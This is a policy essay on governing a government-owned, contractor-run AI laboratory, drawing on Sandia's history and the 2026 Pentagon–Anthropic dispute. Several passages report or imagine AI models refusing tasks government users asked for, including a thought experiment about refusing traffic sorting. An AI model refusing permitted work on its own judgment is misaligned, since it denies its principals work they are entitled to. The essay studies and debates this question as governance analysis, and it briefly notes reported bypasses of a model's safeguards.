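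For a laboratory that trains frontier models, separate staff is probably the best choice. The General Electric case suggests that the laboratory's director also shouldn't report to an executive who is responsible for products. If the laboratory still loses senior people at twice the rate of the parent company's teams for two years in a row, the agency should conclude that separate staff isn't enough and either ask for a full split or look for another operator.

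## Dividing control between the agency and the operator

Under the founding rule of the Energy Department's laboratories, the government decides what a laboratory should do and the contractor decides how to do it. An agency that counts departures and inspects training code is examining how its operator works, which the rule discourages.

Officials answer to the public for the money, so they should choose the goals. The contractor's engineers know more about how to reach those goals, and the government would gain little from hiring a contractor if it dictated their methods. AT&T's 1949 contract at Sandia gave the company especially wide freedom, requiring little more than "good industrial practice". The Atomic Energy Commission still increased its own staff at the site from four people in 1947 to 175 by the middle of 1953, including 71 in security.

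### How the Energy Department supervises an operator

The agency now supervises the operator on a yearly cycle. Before each fiscal year, it issues a performance plan that sets the operator's goals. Federal employees in a field office at the site monitor the work, and the agency scores it at the end of the year. The department's Office of Science, which sponsors ten of the laboratories, gives letter grades on eight goals.

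The operator does much of the checking itself. The Department of Energy's contract for Sandia requires a "contractor assurance system", in which the operator assesses its own work, tracks it against targets and corrects bad trends before they become serious. The operator must also use outside experts. Officials can check fewer individual decisions if the system works well, and more if performance slips and the operator doesn't fix it in time. The operator remains responsible for its failures whether or not officials have checked the work.

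On paper, the agency can overrule the operator on almost anything. It alone decides how closely to supervise. The contracting officer can revise, add or delete the contract's special clauses, including those on oversight, without the operator's agreement. The wording leaves it unclear whether the officer can do this for any reason or only after a change in law or policy. The officer can also stop the work for up to 90 days under the standard federal clause.

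The what-and-how rule is therefore more a custom than a right. Sandia's operator could complain if it thought the agency was interfering with its methods, but these clauses wouldn't entitle it to make the agency stop.

### What the reviews found

Reviewers have complained for decades that the department breaks its own rule. In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola reported that the department and Congress had come to prescribe the laboratories' work in far too much detail. It proposed handing the laboratories to a nonprofit corporation with its own board and the government as a customer, but Congress never did this.

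In 2014 a congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, examined NNSA, the weapons agency. It compared the agency with better-run government programmes, including the naval reactor programme that Rickover built. It found that trust between NNSA and its operators had broken down and that officials checked individual transactions when they should have been judging results. The panel wanted to replace award fees with fixed fees and to reward good operators with longer contracts.

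A commission on the effectiveness of the laboratories, led by Jared Cohon and TJ Glauthier, visited all seventeen and reported in 2015. It counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades, many with similar findings. It recommended giving the laboratories more freedom in return for more openness about their work, and found that relations were generally better at the Office of Science's laboratories than at NNSA's. A joint panel of the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration followed NNSA's reforms for several years. In its final report, in 2020, the panel found that NNSA had made real progress but that burdensome practices remained, and criticised the agency for not measuring whether its changes were working.

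These reviews relied heavily on interviews and site visits, and laboratory managers have a reason to dislike inspections. But reviewers with different backgrounds reached much the same conclusion over 25 years, so the complaint is probably justified.

The best evidence for tighter control comes from the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, which a contractor also ran for NNSA. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found that guards had responded badly to the alarms and that important security equipment had been broken for months. Federal staff had known about some of the repair backlog but hadn't intervened, partly because they thought the contractor's assurance system meant they shouldn't. After the 2014 waste accident at Los Alamos, investigators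 again faulted both the contractor's controls and the field office's oversight.

An agency can evidently impose too many checks on an operator and still miss important problems. At an AI laboratory, officials should spend little time approving travel and small purchases, and much more testing for themselves whether the model weights are secure and the models behave as the operator reports.

### Why the split is harder for AI

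When the operator's researchers choose how to train a model, they also decide what the government can do with it. Suppose the agency asks its laboratory for a model that sorts intercepted messages, and the researchers choose the examples it learns from. If they train it to refuse whenever a message might come from an American, it can't do part of the job. If they train it never to refuse, it will help with an illegal search as readily as a lawful one.

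AI companies already decide what their models will refuse to do. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a "constitution" of general principles. These restrictions are part of the model, so a customer can't simply switch them off. The court noted that restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

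The agency may not be able to order the same model without the refusals, because training a model to drop one refusal can change how it behaves elsewhere. In a thought experiment by jhallard, the government wins a contract without the disputed limits, then finds that the model itself refuses to sort network traffic because the work might be domestic surveillance. Officials demand an equally capable version that complies. The company replies that no such product exists and that officials can't specify it, because nobody fully understands how training a model's values affects its abilities.

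### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

This problem led to a public dispute in 2026. The Defense Department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

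Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the defence department tried to change Anthropic's contract terms. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The department had also threatened to force Anthropic to change its terms by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies.

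Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, also said he doubted that Claude would keep working when the military needed it, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of it in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange.

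On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days. It also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws. The company pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while calling it a danger.

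The courts reached different results. Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation on 27 August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocked the wider measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

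On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law that lets an agency exclude a supplier when someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

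Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, which wouldn't cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors'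 work for it, but it can't enforce the broader measures that Lin blocked.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't hold "a private veto over lawful operations". This is persuasive in wartime, when a supplier's sudden refusal could lead to deaths. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law doesn't yet address what AI can do, and a supplier's refusal may then be one of the few obstacles to mass surveillance.

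### If Anthropic had been an operator

If Anthropic had been running a government-owned laboratory on terms like Sandia's, and the laboratory had trained its own model from scratch, the agency would have owned the weights when Anthropic refused in February. The agency could have kept using the model, assigned the disputed task to another contractor and given that contractor a copy to retrain. It would not have needed to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk to get what it wanted.

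Anthropic would have had less power to prevent a use it opposed, but it could have stayed out of it more easily. If the contract had listed the two prohibited uses from the start, Anthropic's staff could have declined that work and continued with the rest. Some might still have resigned on learning that someone else would retrain their model for those uses.

If the laboratory had merely fine-tuned Claude, the dispute would have gone much as it did, because Anthropic would still have owned the underlying model.

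An official who feared that the company might manipulate a model would have had more to fear from an operator than from a vendor, because an operator trains every new version. But the agency could have inspected the training code and records instead of relying on the company's assurances.

President Trump's order in February covered all federal agencies, so if Anthropic had been running an Energy Department laboratory, it might have lost it because of a quarrel with the Defense Department. An operating contract should therefore provide that a dispute over the parent company's products doesn't suspend the laboratory's work unless the sponsor finds a specific risk there and explains it in writing. This wouldn't stop a determined president, because the government can normally end a contract for its convenience, but it would slow a decision made in anger.

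### Who would decide at the example laboratory

The example laboratory, with a budget of $10 billion a year, needs a clearer division of power than Sandia has. In the proposal below, a large training run is one expected to cost more than $500 million, or 5% of the annual budget.

| Decision | Who normally decides | What the other side can do | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Agency approves the purpose, cost and safety plan; operator chooses the methods | Operator can refuse a run it considers unsafe | Neither can start it alone |
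| Stopping a run | Either side, immediately | Ask for a review within three days | Whoever wants to stop, until the agency's head rules |
| Safety standards | Agency sets the minimum | Operator can propose stricter ones | The stricter standard, until the agency's head rules |
| Permitted uses | Agency, within the law | Operator can decline uses listed in the contract | Agency, but it may need another contractor |
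| Publishing unclassified research | Operator | Agency can object within 30 days on security grounds | Agency on security; otherwise the operator |
| Releasing a model outside government | Agency, after independent tests | Operator can object in writing | Agency |

Starting a training run needs two approvals because a mistake would be expensive and possibly dangerous. Officials should approve the model's purpose and the tests it must pass, but leave the training data and settings to the researchers. The agency should have to answer within 20 working days, since a longer delay could leave the chips idle and the model out of date.

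Stopping a run should be easier than starting one. If a 90-day run costs $1 billion, each day of idle chips wastes about $11 million, so a ten-day false alarm would cost $110 million, or little more than 1% of the annual budget. Nobody should lose pay for stopping a run in good faith. Restarting should require a written explanation of what went wrong or why the alarm was false.

For permitted uses, the agency and the operator should agree on a written specification that lists the tasks each model should do and those it should refuse, with examples of hard cases. The agency would have the final say on the specification, and the operator would choose how to train the model to follow it. The separately owned second laboratory could then test the model, for example by checking that it refuses fewer than 1% of a set of approved tasks. An accidental refusal would be a defect for the operator to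 fix, but secretly training the model to refuse a task would be a breach of contract.

This arrangement settles the what-and-how problem fairly well, because it treats a model's refusals as part of what the government ordered. But it removes the company's ability to stop an abuse by refusing. To make up for this, the agency should send every change to the specification to its inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress, in classified form if necessary, and researchers should be able to complain directly to both. These checks are slower than a refusal by the company and depend on the willingness of people outside the agency to act, but they are more accountable to the public.

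The agency shouldn't be able to suppress a paper by the laboratory's researchers because it is embarrassing, and the operator shouldn't be able to delay one because it would hurt the parent company's products. If the operator hasn't published a paper or explained the delay within 90 days after the agency clears it, the researchers should be free to publish it themselves.

The government's authority over release is unsettled even for private models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 after reports that users could bypass its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials, and Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. Several agencies seem to have improvised the decision. A government-owned laboratory could avoid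 this confusion by naming in advance one official to decide on release.

### When they disagree

The laboratory's director and the head of the field office should have five working days to settle a disagreement. If they can't, the agency's head should have another ten to decide it in writing. Any stop order would stay in force until then. The operator would have to comply with the ruling unless the task was on its list of excluded uses or the operator believed that a training run was unsafe. In those cases the agency could give the work to someone else, but it shouldn't be able to cut the operator's fee for refusing. The agency would also have to give up its power to change these terms without the operator's agreement, because otherwise officials could abandon the arrangement whenever it became inconvenient.

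All of this would require officials who understand the technology. A field office of 50 people paid $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.1% of the budget. About 20 of them should be able to read training code. People with that skill are hard to hire at civil-service pay, so the agency might have to borrow some from the second laboratory.

The arrangement could fail by leaving the agency with too much control or too little. If officials start choosing training data, or approvals regularly take more than 20 days, the agency has taken over the operator's job and should cut the number of decisions that need its approval. If the operator's own assessments are nearly always favourable while the second laboratory keeps finding undisclosed refusals or security failures, the agency has lost control and should pause large training runs until its own staff have checked the operator's work.

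## Keeping the operator replaceable: lobbying, few bidders and handover

An agency can threaten to replace an operator it is unhappy with, but the threat only works if the agency could carry it out. An operator can weaken the threat by lobbying against a competition for its contract, as Lockheed Martin's subsidiary did at Sandia. It can also become so hard to replace that nobody else makes a serious bid, which is the bigger danger at an AI laboratory.

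### How Sandia's operator fought competition

After its parent won the contract to run Sandia in 1993, Sandia Corporation received extensions without competition in 1998 and 2003. Its contract was due to end in September 2012, and in early 2009 it began working to avoid a competition again. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) describes this effort, largely from the laboratory's own documents.

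A team of laboratory employees wrote a "capture strategy" aimed at the new Obama administration. They wanted Lockheed Martin to keep running the laboratory for at least seven more years. If officials insisted on a competition, the team planned to help Lockheed Martin win it, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging bids.

Three consultants advised the team, costing taxpayers up to half a million dollars, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation that obtained a fuller version of the inspector general's report. One was a firm headed by Heather Wilson, a former member of Congress from New Mexico. The other two had worked for the weapons agency NNSA, and at least one had helped oversee the laboratory. Meeting notes show that Wilson's firm advised Lockheed Martin to lobby Congress aggressively but "keep a low profile", and to approach the energy secretary's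 staff, family and friends. Wilson said she never contacted federal officials about the extension.

The team listed the officials who would make the decision and the people who might sway them. Senior managers from the laboratory and Lockheed Martin met the head of NNSA in September 2009. The team wrote in its notes that the NNSA head had easy access to the energy secretary and the deputy secretary, Daniel Poneman. Poneman later proposed using the department's laboratories for AI. A senior laboratory official also made the case to a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation for an extension.

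The main law at issue was the Byrd Amendment, which forbids using federal money to lobby Congress or an agency for the award or renewal of a federal contract. Federal cost rules also bar the government from repaying the cost of improper attempts to influence officials over a contract. The inspector general found apparent violations of both, because the government had paid the employees' salaries and, as far as investigators could tell, the consultants' fees.

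Sandia Corporation replied that any contractor in a long relationship would do the same. It said that the rules for federally funded research centres let it show its sponsor that it was meeting the sponsor's needs, and that officials needed the information to make a good decision. This defence is partly right, since the sponsor has to review a centre before renewing its agreement and the operator knows the most about the centre's work. But it doesn't explain the plan to pressure the energy secretary through Congress. The laboratory's own lawyers had also warned in 2004 that nobody could tolerate "even the suspicion" of Sandia using public money to help its parent in a competition.

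In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle allegations that it violated the Byrd Amendment and the False Claims Act, the law against making false claims for government money, by lobbying from 2008 to 2012, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). The company did not admit liability. It had already repaid $226,378 for the work of Wilson's firm.

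The settlement cost Lockheed Martin less than 4% of the most it could have earned from running Sandia after September 2012. It stayed for another four years and seven months under a series of short extensions without competition, with maximum fees of about $28 million a year, or nearly $130 million in total. We can't tell whether the lobbying helped to win these extensions. When NNSA announced the last one in March 2014, it said it needed time to prepare a full competition. By then its field office had known about the lobbying for a year. An agency that isn't ready to replace its operator may have to extend the contract even when it has good reason not to.

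Lockheed Martin didn't get the long extension it wanted, and it lost the competition to Honeywell in 2016. But officials took about four years to notice its lobbying campaign, and found it by reviewing a consultant's paperwork. An agency with an AI laboratory should review the operator's consulting contracts every year and ask about any staff time spent on renewing the operating contract.

### What the newer contract allows

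The Department of Energy's 2017 contract with Honeywell's subsidiary bars the operator from using the contract's money, directly or indirectly, to influence Congress on pending legislation or spending. The Byrd Amendment still applies, and it also requires companies to disclose some of the lobbying they pay for with their own money, according to *Lobbying for Federal Contract Leads to Byrd Amendment $4.8 Million Penalty* by Renaud and Kenny (2015) of the law firm Wiley.

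These rules restrict whose money pays for lobbying, so Honeywell can lobby for an extension with its own money. That includes the fee it earns at Sandia, because the federal rules don't count a contractor's fee as appropriated money. Under the same terms, an AI company could have its Washington staff do everything that Lockheed Martin's subsidiary did, as long as no laboratory employee helped during paid hours.

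The clause also allows some communication with members of Congress, and this exception is hard to police. Under Lockheed Martin, the laboratory sent New Mexico's delegation a yearly package about its research, at the delegation's request. The package had a section on what Congress could do, which sometimes included requests for funding. A federal official objected in 2009, but the laboratory carried on. Members of Congress would probably ask an AI laboratory for advice often, and its answers on regulation could easily favour the parent company. The agency should get a copy of every written answer on the day the laboratory sends it.

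The rules on campaign money have a similar gap. Federal contractors can't contribute to federal election campaigns or to super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), but the ban covers only the legal entity that holds the contract. Inside Political Law's *In Chevron Case FEC Brings Clarity to the Federal Contractor Ban* (2014) explains that the Federal Election Commission voted five to one to dismiss a complaint against the oil company Chevron because the parent company had made the donation and a distant subsidiary held the contract. A contractor can also run a political fund that its employees pay into, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* points out.

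If a subsidiary signs the operating contract, which is otherwise the best arrangement, the parent can still make political donations unless it holds federal contracts of its own. The agency could ask the parent to give up all political spending, but courts might see that as a restriction on free speech, and it wouldn't bind the company's executives. The agency could more easily defend a term requiring the parent to publish, within ten days, any lobbying about the laboratory and any donation to a member of the committees that fund it.

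### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies already have large lobbying operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

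Much more money went into elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

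Some of this money comes from companies and some from individuals. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it has given $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it goes towards influencing elections. In April the company set up a fund for voluntary employee donations of up to $5,000 a year each, according to *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). An operating contract could cover the company's donations, but probably not Amodei's or Brockman's.

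The total was over $180 million by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The group campaigns for tighter limits on political money, and its figure includes money from investors as well as from companies and executives. Even so, that is more than twice the $90 million annual fee suggested for the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory.

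This spending was mostly about regulation, so it doesn't show that an AI company would fight for an operating contract in the same way. It also didn't work very well. The two networks spent about $23 million on opposite sides of one New York primary, and the candidate Public First backed lost. Stan also reports that most of the Republicans either side supported in the closest races lost.

But extending a contract is much less visible than an election. Few voters would notice if a committee chair asked an agency to give a laboratory's operator three more years, and Sandia's consultants cost very little compared with a congressional campaign. Defence contracts often depend on which places get the jobs and which programmes have supporters in Congress, and jhallard expects the same to happen in AI if the government becomes a dominant customer. Rival companies would help to counter this by lobbying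 for a competition they hoped to win.

The agency can also make competition the default. The contract could end after five years, and extensions could total no more than 12 months unless the agency's head publishes a reason and notifies Congress. To avoid a competition, the operator would then have to persuade officials to change a public plan. At Sandia, by contrast, officials had to organise a competition while the operator worked to stop it.

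### What would stay and what would leave

At most national laboratories, little changes when a new operator takes over. NNSA announced on 16 December 2016 that Honeywell had won the Sandia contract, and the new operator took over on 1 May 2017. It had to submit a transition plan within ten days of the award and a staffing plan within 30 days of the contract's start. Schneidmiller reports that its ten new leaders, about 0.1% of the workforce, talked to their predecessors about the laboratory's day-to-day operations.

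The contract is designed to make the next change of operator just as easy. The operator must be able to transfer all its obligations to a successor if the contracting officer asks. The government owns most of the laboratory's records, and it can demand originals or copies of those the operator owns, such as personnel and purchasing files, and pass them to the successor. If the officer decides not to transfer an obligation, the departing operator has to close it out.

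The table compares Sandia with the illustrative AI laboratory, where 200 of the 1,000 staff come from the company. The AI laboratory is assumed to have a contract like Sandia's that also names model weights as government property.

| | Sandia in 2017 | The AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Site and equipment | Stayed | Stay, but the successor may lose access to rented chips |
| Staff | Nearly all expected to stay | About 800 probably stay; many of the other 200 return to the company |
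| Records and subcontracts | Transferred | Transfer, apart from anything the company has exempted |
| Models trained from scratch | None of this kind | Stay |
| Models the company brought | None of this kind | Depend on the licence |
| The parent's tools | Business systems, with data that had to be transferable | Coding models and training software leave |
| Future improvements | Mostly came from the laboratory's own staff | The parent's next model leaves |

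The 200 people are only a fifth of the staff, but they include nearly everyone who has led a large training run, and they would take their unwritten knowledge with them. Although the government would keep the weights, the laboratory might be out of date within a year.

Chips and data centres are much easier to transfer between AI companies than methods are. jhallard thinks a rival could use new chips straight away and might get an existing data centre working for its own purposes within weeks. Many methods, however, suit only one design of model. For example, a company may build dense models, which use all their weights for every word, or sparse ones, which use only some. That choice affects the equipment it buys, the people it hires and the experiments it can try a year later. A successor used to the other design might prefer to start again, even if it inherited perfect records.

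An operator could lock in the agency this way without doing anything wrong. It would naturally use its own tools, hire people it knows and choose the designs it understands best. Each decision might improve the laboratory while making the operator harder to replace.

### How many companies would bid

Two competitions are a small sample, but they suggest that an agency can't expect many bidders for a large laboratory's contract, even when the laboratory's staff and methods will stay. At least three teams competed for Sandia in 2016: Honeywell, Lockheed Martin with three universities, and a group that included Battelle, Boeing and three universities or university systems. NNSA never published the full number. Two main teams competed for Los Alamos in 2005, one led by the University of California and Bechtel and the other by Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas.

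An AI laboratory might attract fewer bidders. jhallard counts three or four companies that can produce the most advanced models. If one of them is already the operator and another has fallen out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Defense Department, only one or two are left. They might decide not to spend months on a bid against a company that has run the laboratory for five years.

Space launch shows what can happen when the government depends on one supplier. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses to form United Launch Alliance. The Air Force relied on that company to launch nearly all its most important satellites until 2015, when SpaceX was certified as an alternative. NASA then came to depend on SpaceX to carry astronauts, because Boeing's spacecraft had serious problems. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk said SpaceX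 would begin to retire its Dragon spacecraft, which was then the only American vehicle taking people to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA could not have replaced Dragon quickly if he had carried it out.

The government was only a customer in both cases, whereas an AI laboratory's sponsor would own the site and the models trained there. But the laboratory would still need somebody who could keep training new models, unlike a satellite, which doesn't need its rocket once it is in orbit.

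#### Whether competition solves the problem

AI may change too fast for this kind of dependence to last. Several companies are close to the frontier, and jhallard notes that they overtake each other within weeks. A rival AI company could bring the laboratory a model it already has, whereas a new rocket takes years to develop. The Defense Department took only months to replace Anthropic's models for most of its classified work.

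Falling training costs also make the operator easier to replace. Suppose the cost of reproducing a given model falls by two thirds each year. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $330 million to reproduce a year later and $110 million after two years. The laboratory could replace a lost model for about 1% of its annual budget if it were willing to wait.

This is a good reply for an agency that only needs a capable model. It could drop the old operator, license a competitor's model and be working normally within months. But it would then depend on the new company, and it would lose much of the benefit of having its own laboratory. A new model wouldn't include the old one's training on classified data or its agreed list of permitted and refused tasks, so staff would have to redo that work and test the results. Cheap reproduction would also give the laboratory an old model,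 while training a leading one could remain expensive.

Competition may also weaken over time. In one future that jhallard imagines, a government picks a champion and gives it resources and preferential treatment. Competitors leave the market, and the champion slows down because it no longer has to keep up with them. One laboratory probably wouldn't drive out companies with large commercial businesses, but it could discourage them from competing for government work, which would be enough to leave the agency with a single bidder.

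On balance, competition makes it fairly easy to replace a model, but replacing an operator is still much harder. The agency has to prepare for a change of operator while it still has several companies to choose from.

### A handover at the example laboratory

On the earlier timetable, the company's subsidiary runs the illustrative laboratory for five years from November 2028. The agency should plan the November 2033 handover before the first operator arrives, because many of the terms would be hard to add later.

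| What a successor needs | What the agency requires from the first day | How the agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Complete copies, including versions saved during training, in storage that the agency controls | Its own staff load and run a copy every month |
| Training data | Copies of everything used, with licences that can pass to a successor | An outside engineer rebuilds a random part of the data |
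| Code and settings | Everything stored at the laboratory | Staff run the code without any connection to the parent |
| Reasons for decisions | A dated log that includes failed experiments | Someone new has to explain an old decision from the log |
| Chips, power and software | Supplier contracts that the agency can transfer | Each supplier confirms this in writing |
| Leadership | A deputy from outside the parent for every senior researcher | The deputies lead the work for a month each year |

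The log of failures is easy to neglect. A successor that has only the final recipe won't know which changes the first team tried and rejected, and could waste a training run retrying one. Researchers dislike documenting failed attempts, so the agency should pay for a few people whose only job is to record decisions as they are made.

#### Working without the parent

For two weeks every year, the laboratory should rehearse a change of operator by working without the parent company's tools, models or advice. If this made it a fifth less productive, the rehearsal would cost about $77 million, or 0.8% of the annual budget. Some slowdown is to be expected when staff lose good tools. But if model training stops altogether, the laboratory isn't yet ready to change operators, and managers should fix whatever stopped it before the next large training run.

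#### The retraining test

The second rehearsal would test whether another company could retrain the laboratory's model. The agency would hold this rehearsal in the second and fourth years of the contract.

It would first choose one of the laboratory's recent models at random, so that the operator couldn't prepare perfect records for just one. It would then invite 15 engineers from a rival AI company to work at the site with the government's copies of the data, code and log. They would get nothing that the operator had exempted from the government's licence. They would have two tasks:

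1. Train a small version of the model from scratch, with 2% of the computing used for the original. If the original cost $1 billion, this would cost about $20 million.
2. Restart the full-size training run from a saved version and keep it going for three days. For a 90-day run, this would cost about $33 million.

The small version would test whether the records are complete, and the restarted run would test whether the engineers can operate the full system. Neither would prove that the engineers could finish a new frontier model, because some problems appear only late in a large run. Both tests would still be much better evidence than a written transition plan.

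The visitors would pass if, within 90 days, their small model scored within 5% of one that the operator had trained with the same amount of computing. The separately owned second laboratory would choose the tests and keep them secret. The visitors could ask the operator up to 20 questions, and each one would be evidence of a gap in the records.

If the visitors failed, the agency would need to find out why. It could give the small-model task to laboratory employees who hadn't worked on the original. If both groups failed, the records are probably inadequate. If only the visitors failed, they may need more time to learn how the laboratory works, which a longer handover could provide. If the visitors failed because they lacked exempt material, the operator should either license it to its successors or replace it.

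The visitors would learn some of the operator's methods, so they should not work on their own company's models for a year. That would cost their employer about $21 million, based on the earlier estimate of profit per researcher, and the agency should pay it. With a second small model for the employees' group, the whole test would cost about $94 million, or just under 1% of one year's budget. It would also give the agency a rival to the operator that knew the laboratory well enough to make a serious bid.

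#### The final two years

The agency should announce the competition in November 2031 and choose the winner by March 2033. That would leave eight months for the handover, twice as long as Sandia's formal transition. If the winner brought 200 people at Anthropic's average pay and they worked alongside the 200 they were replacing for all eight months, the extra salaries would cost about $170 million.

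During those months, the new team should lead one moderately large training run while the old team watches and answers questions. The departing company should let its people accept jobs with the successor, and should give them any shares it has already promised. The agency could hold back half of the last year's fee, or $45 million, until the new team has finished a run on its own.

If the laboratory fails the retraining test in its second year, the agency should withhold the performance-based part of the fee, give the operator six months to correct the records, and repeat the test. If it fails again in the fourth year, a competition would probably produce only one credible bid. The agency should then extend the contract by no more than a year and use that time to have a second team train a new model, either from scratch or, if necessary, from one that anyone can download. The new model might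 be worse than the old one, but the agency could give it to another operator.
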